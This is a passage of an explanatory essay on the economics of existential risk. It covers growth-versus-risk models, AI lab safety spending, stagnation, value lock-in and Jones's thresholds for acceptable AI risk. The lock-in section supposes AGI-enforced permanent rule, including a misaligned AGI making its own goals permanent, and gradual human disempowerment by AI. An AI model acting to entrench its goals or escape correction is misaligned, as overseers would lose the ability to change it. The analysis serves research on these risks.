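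The 65 percent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change and chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear. The simulation shows how much the answer depends on the period considered. Over the 25 years before the peak, the growing world's cumulative risk is about 3.2 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for a world that halts today. The halted world's chance of survival takes about 430 years to fall below 65 percent.

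In this model, technology advances at 2 percent a year regardless of its consequences, and all the protection comes from limits on use and spending on safety. If nobody could enforce those limits or pay for safety, x would stay at 1 and the hazard would keep rising with technology. The table applies the simulation's numbers to that case.

| Years from now | Growth of 2%, no limits | Growth of 4%, no limits | Halt today |
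|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% survive | 85% | 95% |
| 100 | 73% | 26% | 90% |
| 200 | 7% | practically 0% | 82% |
| 300 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 74% |

Catastrophe is certain in the long run in all three columns, but the speed of progress greatly affects when it happens. In this model, faster progress lowers risk only for a civilization that will eventually restrain how people use what it invents.

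### Risk from the act of inventing

The model so far contains only state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on speed as well:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how the danger changes when more experiments happen at once. If ζ is 1, the risk from each experiment does not depend on how many others are under way. Doubling the speed then doubles the hazard per year but halves the years needed for the same experiments, so the total risk stays the same. The economist Charles Jones made this assumption in a model he compared to Russian roulette. Bostrom's urn suggests it too, since drawing balls faster does not change their color.

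If policy does not respond, the risk from a given stretch of technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed of progress reduces this risk by about 29 percent if ζ is 0.5 and doubles it if ζ is 2. A value above 1 would make sense if, for instance, safety inspectors could properly check one new kind of laboratory but not five at once.

If all risk is transitional, a complete halt is the safest path because the dangerous experiments never take place. Slowing down only delays them. Stopping completely might therefore still be safest even if halving the speed of progress makes no difference to the risk or increases it.

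The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. Suppose a stretch of technological progress takes a century at today's speed, and state risk and transition risk each add 0.1 to X.

| Speed | State risk | Total if ζ = 1 | Total if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Today's | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.425 |

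When ζ is 1, faster progress is always safer, though the gains shrink as speed increases. When ζ is 2, today's speed happens to be the safest, but if transition risk were four times as large, the safest speed would be half of today's. Progress at a tenth of today's speed is dangerous in both cases because the state risk lasts for a thousand years.

Policy can change these results, because faster progress makes each year more dangerous and so gives the planner a reason to spend more on safety that year. Once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before that spending begins, the threshold is still 1. In the simulation, it begins about 25 years from today.

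Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit, because it treats one safety measure as protecting against every experiment. Testing wastewater for new diseases comes close to this, since it works equally well however many laboratories are active, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They offer the model only to show that policy can change whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, and they think faster progress would probably not tend to lower transition risk in other plausible models.

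### When safety does not speed up too

The argument for speed assumes that dangerous and protective inventions accelerate together, or that policy responds when they don't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what happens if neither is true. Let the hazard be

δ = A / (1 + t)².

Here technology always adds danger, while something else, such as slowly improving institutions, makes the world safer at a rate that technology cannot change. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5), X is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 14 percent. If faster progress makes A grow as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5). It still falls toward zero, but too slowly for X to be finite, so the chance of survival is zero. Halting technology at A = 1 gives the best of the three results, with X equal to 1 and a 37 percent chance of survival.

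This reverses the conclusion about stagnation. In the earlier models, a halt is fatal because it freezes the protections along with the dangers. Here the protections keep improving without new technology, so humanity becomes safer as time passes. Much of the dispute over speed is therefore about what safety depends on. Vaccines and sensors depend on technology and wealth, so they should arrive sooner if everything accelerates. Treaties, trust between governments and experience with a new machine probably depend more on time.

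*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that is developing advanced AI and divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. The knowledge gained from safety research makes every later model less dangerous. In this model, slowing development adds months of state risk (the danger that accumulates over time) and leaves transition risk (the danger of moving to a new technology) unchanged, so slowing down alone raises the total risk. It helps only if the laboratory uses the extra time for effective safety research.

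Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, the chance of losing control of AI is 75 percent if development runs at full speed for 18 months. The laboratory could instead begin by devoting all its computing power to safety, and then develop the same models at the original pace. Computing power grows fourfold in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to repeat the original schedule instead of half, and much of the rest can go to safety. In one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8 percent, and the value of services to customers over five years falls by 13 percent. That assumes safety research is at least productive enough for the laboratory to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling without falling more than a year behind. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and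 Gan describes the inputs as judgments. The model still fairly answers the claim that delay only prolongs the danger, because it includes the risk added by a longer period of danger, and useful safety work can outweigh that risk in the results.

In the online discussion of an early draft, one commenter raised a related argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that building unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than building safe AI, and gains more from extra computing power. If so, greater wealth and faster progress would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI, even if the world spent the same share on each.

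### Who sets the policy

The planner in the model represents all of humanity and never misjudges risk. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks this leaves out most of the problem. A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war, and would have prepared for a coronavirus pandemic after the SARS outbreak. In a passage quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argues that if governments could coordinate and understood the risks, the world could have very low existential risk and high consumption. If they can't, greater wealth may not be enough to make the world safe, because a rich country may still fund dangerous weapons for fear that a rival will conquer it.

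One reply is that impatience matters more than division between countries. The United States might be willing to pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk if it cared as much about foreigners as about its own citizens, but many thousands of times as much if it cared as much about people in the distant future as about those alive now. The model already includes an impatient planner, so on this view the problem it leaves out is the smaller one. This reply is plausible for dangers that come from carelessness or cost-cutting, but much less convincing for arms races, where each side creates the danger on purpose and greater concern for the long-term future may make victory seem more important.

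*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk from AI, accepts the Kuznets curve but makes the same exception for a lack of coordination. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the planner with competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of a cutoff the industry is on.

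Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge much of this. They say the effect of speed may shrink or reverse if policy is far from optimal, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that policy is indeed far from optimal. But they put the burden of proof on those who favor slowing down, who must show that policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth would bring. That standard seems too demanding, because a leap of ten years in the simulation raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, and a policy failure need not be very severe to outweigh that.

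They also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Faster progress helps in their model largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They point out that Andreessen's manifesto could be read as opposing any strict regulation, and that their results would not support that position. They do not oppose narrow measures against particular dangers, as long as these slow general progress only a little.

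### How the paper changed

The argument has become more careful with each version. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner modeled a society that divides its workers and scientists between ordinary goods and safety. He concluded that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but that under some conditions nothing could prevent an eventual catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the 2020 version as supporting faster growth only under some scenarios. The 2024 version, written with Trammell, dropped the division of workers and treated the growth of technology as given, which made the basic effect of speed on risk easier to see.

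In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask the better question of what growth rate would minimize cumulative risk. They conclude that this rate is typically positive and could easily be high. Faster progress both raises consumption and lowers risk until growth reaches that rate, after which people must weigh more consumption against more risk. This framing allows that progress may already be too fast, a possibility that the title and tone of the earlier debate tended to hide. Gan cites a 2026 version that again separates the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress.

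It is easy to read too much into this. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concludes that zero growth is never the safe option once any risk exists. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, the safest growth rate may be finite if experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once, and that rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This is true over an endless future, but over 500 years a tiny state risk might hardly matter.

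### Is standing still dangerous?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that stagnation at today's level of technology would be a serious danger, because people would still have nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens but would stop developing better defenses. He compared humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stay in one place and will be safe only at the top. He thought stagnation could last for a very long time, though some society might eventually start growing again. Aschenbrenner had already concluded from his model, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, that "it is stagnation that is risky".

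The simulation gives a rough estimate of how a pause in progress would affect survival. If progress stopped today for 300 years and then resumed, the world would face 300 extra years at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. This would add 0.3 to X and lower the chance of long-run survival from 65 to 48 percent. If people halved the hazard during the pause, by reducing arsenals and using existing medicine better, the chance would be 56 percent. The result depends mainly on how dangerous today's technology would be during the pause.

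Estimates of that danger vary widely. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's post, one commenter started from Ord's figures, removed AI and unforeseen dangers, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, and estimated a risk of between 0.3 and 4 percent a century if progress stopped now. Another assumed a present risk of 1 percent a century and guessed that a halt would lower it only to 0.8 percent, because most of it comes from existing arsenals and an unstable climate. Both estimates are well below the simulation's 0.1 percent a year, which amounts to almost 10 percent a century.

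This difference affects the earlier comparison, in which a halted world had to last 1,750 years to match the value of 500 years of progress. At the simulation's rate, such a world would have a 17 percent chance of lasting that long. The chance would be 49 percent at a rate of 4 percent a century and 87 percent at 0.8 percent. A halt could therefore be a poor choice or a fairly safe one, depending on the rate, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

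A world that halts progress might also be safer at first than one that continues. *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that if risk is low now and the coming peak is very high, stagnation might be better than crossing the peak. In the models, a halted world must eventually fail, but halting could still spare people who would have died at the peak. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that society would keep changing even if technology stopped, so the present level of safety would not last. But it describes the choice as one between two sets of risks, and does not assume that stopping is always more dangerous.

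Stagnation may also happen without anyone choosing it. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones considers what happens if the population shrinks. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Women in most rich countries now have well under two children on average. If the world average settled at 1.5, each generation would be almost 30 percent smaller than the last, a decline of about 1 percent a year.

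New ideas come from people, so a shrinking population produces fewer of them. If the number of researchers falls 1 percent a year forever, all the research still to come adds up to only 100 years of today's effort. In Jones's simplest model, that research can raise living standards only to a fixed limit of e^(g/η) times their present level, where g is the current growth rate of ideas and η (eta) is the rate at which the population falls. With g at 2 percent and η at 1 percent, the limit is about 7 times. If ideas also get harder to find as knowledge grows, the limit is

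(1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

where β here measures how quickly they get harder to find. With β at 3, close to what Jones and three colleagues estimated for the American economy in 2020, living standards never even double. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Knowledge stops growing while the population slowly disappears.

Population decline is unlikely to cause extinction by itself within the next few centuries. Ten billion people shrinking by 1 percent a year would still number about 67 million after 500 years, and it would take more than 1,400 years for fewer than 5,000 to remain. But the decline might stop technological growth before humanity has learned to protect itself. Even slow growth is not enough in the simulation. With the parameter values it uses, technology must eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time, or the hazard falls too slowly for long-run survival.

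There are several reasons to think growth would not stop. Many talented people in poor countries never get the chance to do research. If the world used ten times as much of its talent, the limit in the example above would rise from 1.9 times present living standards to 3.9. Fertility might also recover, because groups that have many children make up a growing share of each generation if those children also have large families. Governments could make it easier to raise a family, though the policies tried so far have had modest effects.

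The strongest reply is that if AI can do most research, the number of human researchers hardly matters, and growth could accelerate while the population falls. MacAskill himself, writing with Moorhouse three years after his book, thought AI of this kind fairly likely within two decades. But such AI also accounts for most of the risk in Ord's estimate. If it doesn't arrive, the stagnation Jones describes becomes more likely, and much of the danger that people hope to avoid by slowing down becomes less likely.

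## Accounting for outcomes that become permanent

The calculations so far mostly concern whether civilization survives. But humanity could survive for thousands of years under rulers or values that make life far worse than it needs to be. In the past, people who lived under a terrible regime could expect it to end one day. If technology lets such a regime last as long as civilization does, preventing extinction is not enough, and some ways of preventing extinction could do lasting harm.

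### Lock-in and ordinary persistence

Some institutions have lasted a very long time without advanced technology. Genetic evidence suggests that members of many Indian castes have rarely married outside their own group for thousands of years. But nobody could guarantee that this custom would continue, and laws, migration or new beliefs could have ended it. An institution is locked in when such a reversal has become extremely unlikely.

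*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about how some feature of civilization will turn out in the long run, after which only a few outcomes remain likely. For example, if four ideologies each have a 25 percent chance of eventually governing the world, and a war raises the chance of one of them to 97 percent, the war locks in that ideology, even if it needs another century to spread. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) prefers this definition because it covers rulers who could change course but never will. He accepts that no sharp line separates lock-in from other lasting effects.

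Constant change throughout recorded history does not rule out a permanent outcome, though it seems to be evidence against one. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. The comparison does not show that history will settle. How likely that is depends on why earlier regimes changed and whether technology could remove those causes.

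### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In early excerpts on the website Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's government lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or only by accident. If their short lives were accidental, future rulers could learn to avoid these failures.

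He considers succession the key to a long-lived regime, because a new leader may not share the founder's commitment. Some dictators hand power to their sons, as the Kim family in North Korea has done twice. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011), a study of 258 postwar dictators who were not monarchs, found that elites accepted a ruler's son when they had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. This fits the theory that the elites feared a power struggle more than they disliked the son.

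Even a good method of succession fails if a regime has to use it often enough. Suppose leaders change every 25 years and each successor has a 90 percent chance of continuing the regime. The regime's chance of surviving the 40 successions in a thousand years is 0.9 to the 40th power, or about 1.5 percent. If leaders ruled for 250 years each, there would be only four successions, and the chance would be about 66 percent.

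Foreign rivals make succession harder. A totalitarian state that ignores freer countries falls dangerously far behind them, but if its future leaders learn from those countries, they may lose faith in their own system. A world government would not face this dilemma, since it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore sees great danger in any technology that solves the problem of succession and in any movement toward world government.

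The ruling group can also break apart. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contains a treatise on how a party might rule forever. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, Caplan objects that Orwell greatly underrated conflict between factions inside the party. Caplan expects such conflict to destabilize most totalitarian regimes. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, adds that resistance from the population and a gradual drift in values could also destabilize them.

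To make a regime permanent, technology would have to remove nearly all of the causes that end regimes. Suppose that succession, foreign rivals, rebellion and drifting values each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of ending a regime. The combined risk is about 2 percent a year, so the regime lasts about 50 years on average. If immortal leaders eliminate the risk from succession, the average rises only to about 67 years. Even if only one cause remains, the regime has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

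### How technology could remove the causes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could deal with several of these causes together. MacAskill illustrates their argument with a dominant world power whose government wants to enforce a constitution forever. The government trains an AGI to have that goal and puts it in charge of police and military robots that stop anyone from building disloyal ones. The government also stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as the working AGIs learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

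Copying makes this different from earlier attempts at permanent rule. If each of ten stored copies has a 1 percent chance of being damaged each year, and the government replaces damaged copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a war or a shared flaw could damage many at once. Finnveden and his coauthors conclude that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

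Checking whether a new case fits the goal may be harder than storing the goal. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But in 1791, three years after the states ratified it, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Copies of one AGI would agree with each other, but they would have to learn about a changed world before they could judge a new case, and learning might change their judgment. The plan also depends on giving an AGI a complicated goal reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. If the attempt failed, the AGI might use the same methods to make its own goals permanent.

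Longer lives would let dictators put off succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped aging would do less to protect his rule, because it would keep one Stalin alive without making his subordinates loyal.

Rulers might also choose the values of the next generation. Most new minds may eventually be AI systems whose values their designers could choose, and parents might be able to choose their children's values too. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely. The dictator would then not need surveillance or terror, so the regime might not look totalitarian. Democracies could make a similar mistake by designing children who can never question the moral views of their parents' time.

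Even without such designs, the values of a population can shift because people with some beliefs have more children than others. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a forum discussion, one participant suggests that a world government could stop this by sterilizing everyone and deciding who may reproduce. Adults could also make their own beliefs permanent if they learned to edit their minds. MacAskill gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses a faith that no evidence could shake, and MacAskill expects social pressure to push ordinary people toward similar choices.

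New inventions would also eventually stop disrupting the established order, once a civilization had discovered nearly everything. A ruler does not need all these technologies at the start. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, describes a dictator who can at first hold power for only ten years. He uses that time to find ways to rule for twenty more, and AGI arrives within those twenty years.

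Claims on resources in space could have permanent effects even without a world government. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group could plausibly defend its own star system against a far stronger attacker. The attacker would have to cross light-years and hit small targets, while the defender could surround itself with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the groups that arrive first might keep their territory forever, along with their values and forms of government. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but the United States and several other countries already let companies own what they extract there. Settling other stars would take far longer than mining the moon, but early ownership rules could influence who is able to go.

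MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ). He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or AI taking control. This estimate is a personal judgment. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper, he writes that he is not very confident such events will occur.

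### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of their future without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need their cooperation. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, every company and government agency has a reason to replace people, and those that hold back lose to competitors. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it.

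Today, people can often use one kind of influence to protect another, for example by electing a government that taxes and regulates powerful companies. Kulveit and his coauthors worry that this protection would weaken if people became unnecessary to the economy, the state and the production of culture at about the same time. Companies could use their wealth to change the law, and AI-made media could change what voters want. People might remain alive, and even comfortable for a while, but have no way to reverse the process.

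One reply is that people would still vote and own the companies, and that loyal AI assistants might represent them better than politicians do. These protections are valuable, but they depend on the state continuing to enforce election and property laws once it no longer needs most of its citizens. Kulveit and his coauthors point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. The comparison is only suggestive, because Norway is both rich in oil and democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so the institutions that exist before AI replaces most workers may matter a great deal.

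### Futures between the best and the worst

How much lock-in matters depends on the range of possible futures. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this rule works only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, an assumption it calls Dichotomy. Bostrom himself has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if many futures of intermediate value are about equally likely.

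In the paper's main example, terrorists have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian rule and loss of cultural diversity would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a free future is worth 1, refusing the world government is worth 0.99 in expectation and accepting it is worth 0.95. Following maxipok would nevertheless mean accepting it. The world government would be the better choice only if it removed a risk above 5 percent.

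To separate the two effects, let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if it does. The change in value from any action is then

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

The first term is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving world better. For the world government, these terms are 0.01 and −0.05. If Dichotomy is true, the second term is always tiny and Maxipok is a good rule.

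The simplest defense of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually become an excellent one. People with enormous wealth might satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest on doing good. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that some selfish wants, such as the wish to be richer than everyone else, have no limit, and that people might spend their fortunes on mistaken ideals. A dictator could also learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it.

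Dichotomy might also be true if there is a limit to how good a world can be, since many pleasant futures would then be close to that limit. A hundred billion people living free and happy lives seems like most of what anyone could hope for. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that suffering does not seem to have such a limit. A world of torture seems about ten times worse if it is ten times larger. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, so making a terrible one less terrible could be extremely valuable.

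The remaining defense is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make every future that misses it nearly worthless by comparison. The paper takes no position on this. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is weak evidence that the very best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. But the senses respond less and less to each further increase in light or sound, and pleasure may work the same way.

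Even an extreme difference of this kind would not establish Dichotomy if different groups controlled different parts of the future. If a group that makes the best use of resources holds 30 percent of them, the future has roughly 30 percent of its potential value. This seems to be the paper's strongest argument, because the world has never had only one set of values. It makes intermediate futures plausible but does not show that people today know how to improve them.

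### A worked example

Suppose that humanity has a 50 percent chance of flourishing (value 1), a 40 percent chance of a locked-in order worth 0.1, and a 10 percent chance of extinction (value 0). These inputs are illustrative. The expected value of the future is

0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54.

Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise the chance of flourishing to 55.6 percent and of lock-in to 44.4 percent, if its probability were divided between them in proportion to their current chances. The future would then be worth 0.60. Turning half the chance of lock-in into flourishing, while leaving extinction at 10 percent, would make the future worth 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.72. That is a gain of 0.18, three times the 0.06 gained by eliminating the risk of extinction.

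This result depends on how bad the locked-in order is. The table changes only the value assigned to that order and keeps the probabilities the same. Negative values represent worlds worse than extinction.

| Value of the locked-in order | Expected value at the start | Change from removing extinction | Change from turning half the lock-in into flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
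| 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | +0.03 | +0.30 |
| −1.5 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.50 |

If the locked-in order is worth more than about 0.6, preventing extinction is the better choice. If that order is bad enough, preventing extinction alone makes the expected future slightly worse, because it also makes the locked-in order more likely.

In the example, removing the whole risk of extinction is worth as much as turning one sixth of the lock-in into flourishing. The choice between them depends on which would take less effort, which the example does not show. The example is also a weaker objection to Bostrom than it may appear, because he counts a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe, and a world at a tenth of its possible value would probably qualify. His rule fails more clearly when the loss is permanent but moderate,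 as in the 5 percent loss under the world government.

MacAskill suggests another reason why extinction might be less bad than a calculation that assigns zero value to everything after it implies. He thinks another species would probably develop a civilization on Earth within a few hundred million years of human extinction, and that aliens might settle this part of space if none did. If those civilizations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 percent less, which would reduce the 0.06 above to 0.015. But a successor species would not make up for the loss to the people who died, or to anyone who cares about humanity in particular. The idea also has little bearing on the next few centuries, because no replacement would have had time to evolve.

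### Whether anything would be permanent

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AGI would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities, firms and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly. He adds that software does not age, but stops working properly as everything around it changes. Immortality also does not give anyone control of the world, since immortal beings could compete with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI rapidly becoming more powerful than everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

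Hanson is right that immortality is not sufficient, but his examples do not fully answer Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, because a city cannot reload its founders to check whether the current council still agrees with them. His point about competition is stronger, since a regime with rivals must adapt or fall behind, as Caplan also observed. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That limit matters for a claim about eternity, but a regime that lasted 500 years would already determine most of the value of the next few centuries.

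In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". In a 2008 chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5 percent per century. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but it includes every kind of lock-in, most of them much milder than totalitarian rule. There are no records of similar events on which to base either estimate.

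It is also hard to know which permanent changes would be good. Many governments in 1700 would presumably have locked in slavery and religious conformity if they could have, and people today may be making moral mistakes that are just as serious. Yet most people would be glad to see the ban on slavery last forever. MacAskill thinks two countries might both benefit from an AGI-enforced treaty that saved them from war. Long-run survival may also require a kind of lock-in, because the hazard rate has to fall toward zero and stay there.

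In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls the resulting difficulty the lock-in paradox. To keep a single set of values from becoming permanent, the world may have to make some institutions permanent, such as free speech or limits on how large any one country can grow. He hopes for a long period in which humanity is safe and can debate what kind of future it wants before making irreversible choices. Hanson answers that any authority strong enough to limit competition between nations could become the lasting central power MacAskill fears. Caplan has the same worry about using world government to prevent other catastrophes, and thinks unification might be the greater threat. *Stable totalitarianism* likewise warns that global cooperation against other dangers could lead to totalitarian rule.

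The paradox also applies to unrestrained progress. If nobody can stop dangerous inventions from being developed, those inventions could include the tools of permanent rule, and whoever gained control of them first could decide what everyone else may build. Restraint by many independent authorities would be safer in this respect than restraint by one, though harder to coordinate.

Institutions can also limit how long their own decisions last. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major treaties, particularly those on digital minds and space, include clauses that require governments to reauthorize them. It also suggests a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources. Reauthorization clauses would let later generations correct a mistake without a war or revolution, but only if those generations still have enough power to refuse renewal. AGI-enforced rule or a gradual loss of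 influence would take that power away.

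## Working out how much risk a gain is worth

To compare a benefit with a risk of extinction, we need an exchange rate. Economists usually infer one from everyday choices, such as accepting a slightly higher risk of death for better pay or spending money to reduce that risk. Most of the calculations below concern AI, but the first would apply to any technology that makes people richer and might kill them.

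### When to stop

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with the value of a year of life. In American estimates, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, a ratio denoted v.

Suppose that an AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g for each year it runs, and that each year it also has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year of running it gains g, measured in years of consumption, and loses v with probability δ. Continuing is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, so people should stop when

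v = g/δ.

Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides, so they cancel. As people grow richer, v rises, because extra consumption becomes less valuable relative to life. So if a technology stays dangerous, people should at some point stop using it, even if it is very productive.

With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, that point is v = 10. How soon people reach it depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1 (log utility), v rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. To raise v from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so people stop after about 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken about a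 4 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 3, they stop after 2.4 years.

Jones calls his figures for the annual risk completely made up, so the table applies his rule to four values of that risk, with growth still at 10 percent.

| Annual risk | γ = 1: years, rise in consumption, total risk | γ = 2: years, rise in consumption, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 1.2 million-fold, 50% | 11 years, 3-fold, 5% |
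| 1% | 40 years, 55-fold, 33% | 4.5 years, 1.6-fold, 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 1.9-fold, 10% | 0.9 years, 1.1-fold, 1% |
| 2% | never start | never start |

In the first two rows, log utility strangely implies that people should accept more total risk when the technology is safer per year, because they should keep using it until they are extremely rich. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total risk they should accept approaches 63 percent. This seems a good reason not to trust log utility for gains this large, even if it describes ordinary choices fairly well. With γ at 2, the total risk eventually falls toward zero as the technology becomes safer.

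The rule's answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and should want the AI to run for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse to start. A single decision for the whole world therefore has to favor some people's v over others', and the figure of 6 comes from one of the richest countries.

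### Why longer lives change the answer

The stopping rule leaves out ordinary growth and any improvement in health. In a second model, Jones adds both, and replaces the annual danger with a single one when people adopt the technology. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If U is the expected total of discounted wellbeing, the highest acceptable risk is

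δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

He finds these limits:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most about 7.1 percent. On a scale where a year at today's consumption is worth 6, a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7, so wealth can add at most one seventh of the final value. At the model's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which leaves one fourteenth, or about 7.1 percent.

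Longer lives have no such limit, because a second century of life can be as good as the first. With γ at 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of 4.9 percent. The same formula gives about 26 percent for longer lives alone, with growth still at 2 percent. The case for taking large risks with technology therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth, unless utility is close to logarithmic.

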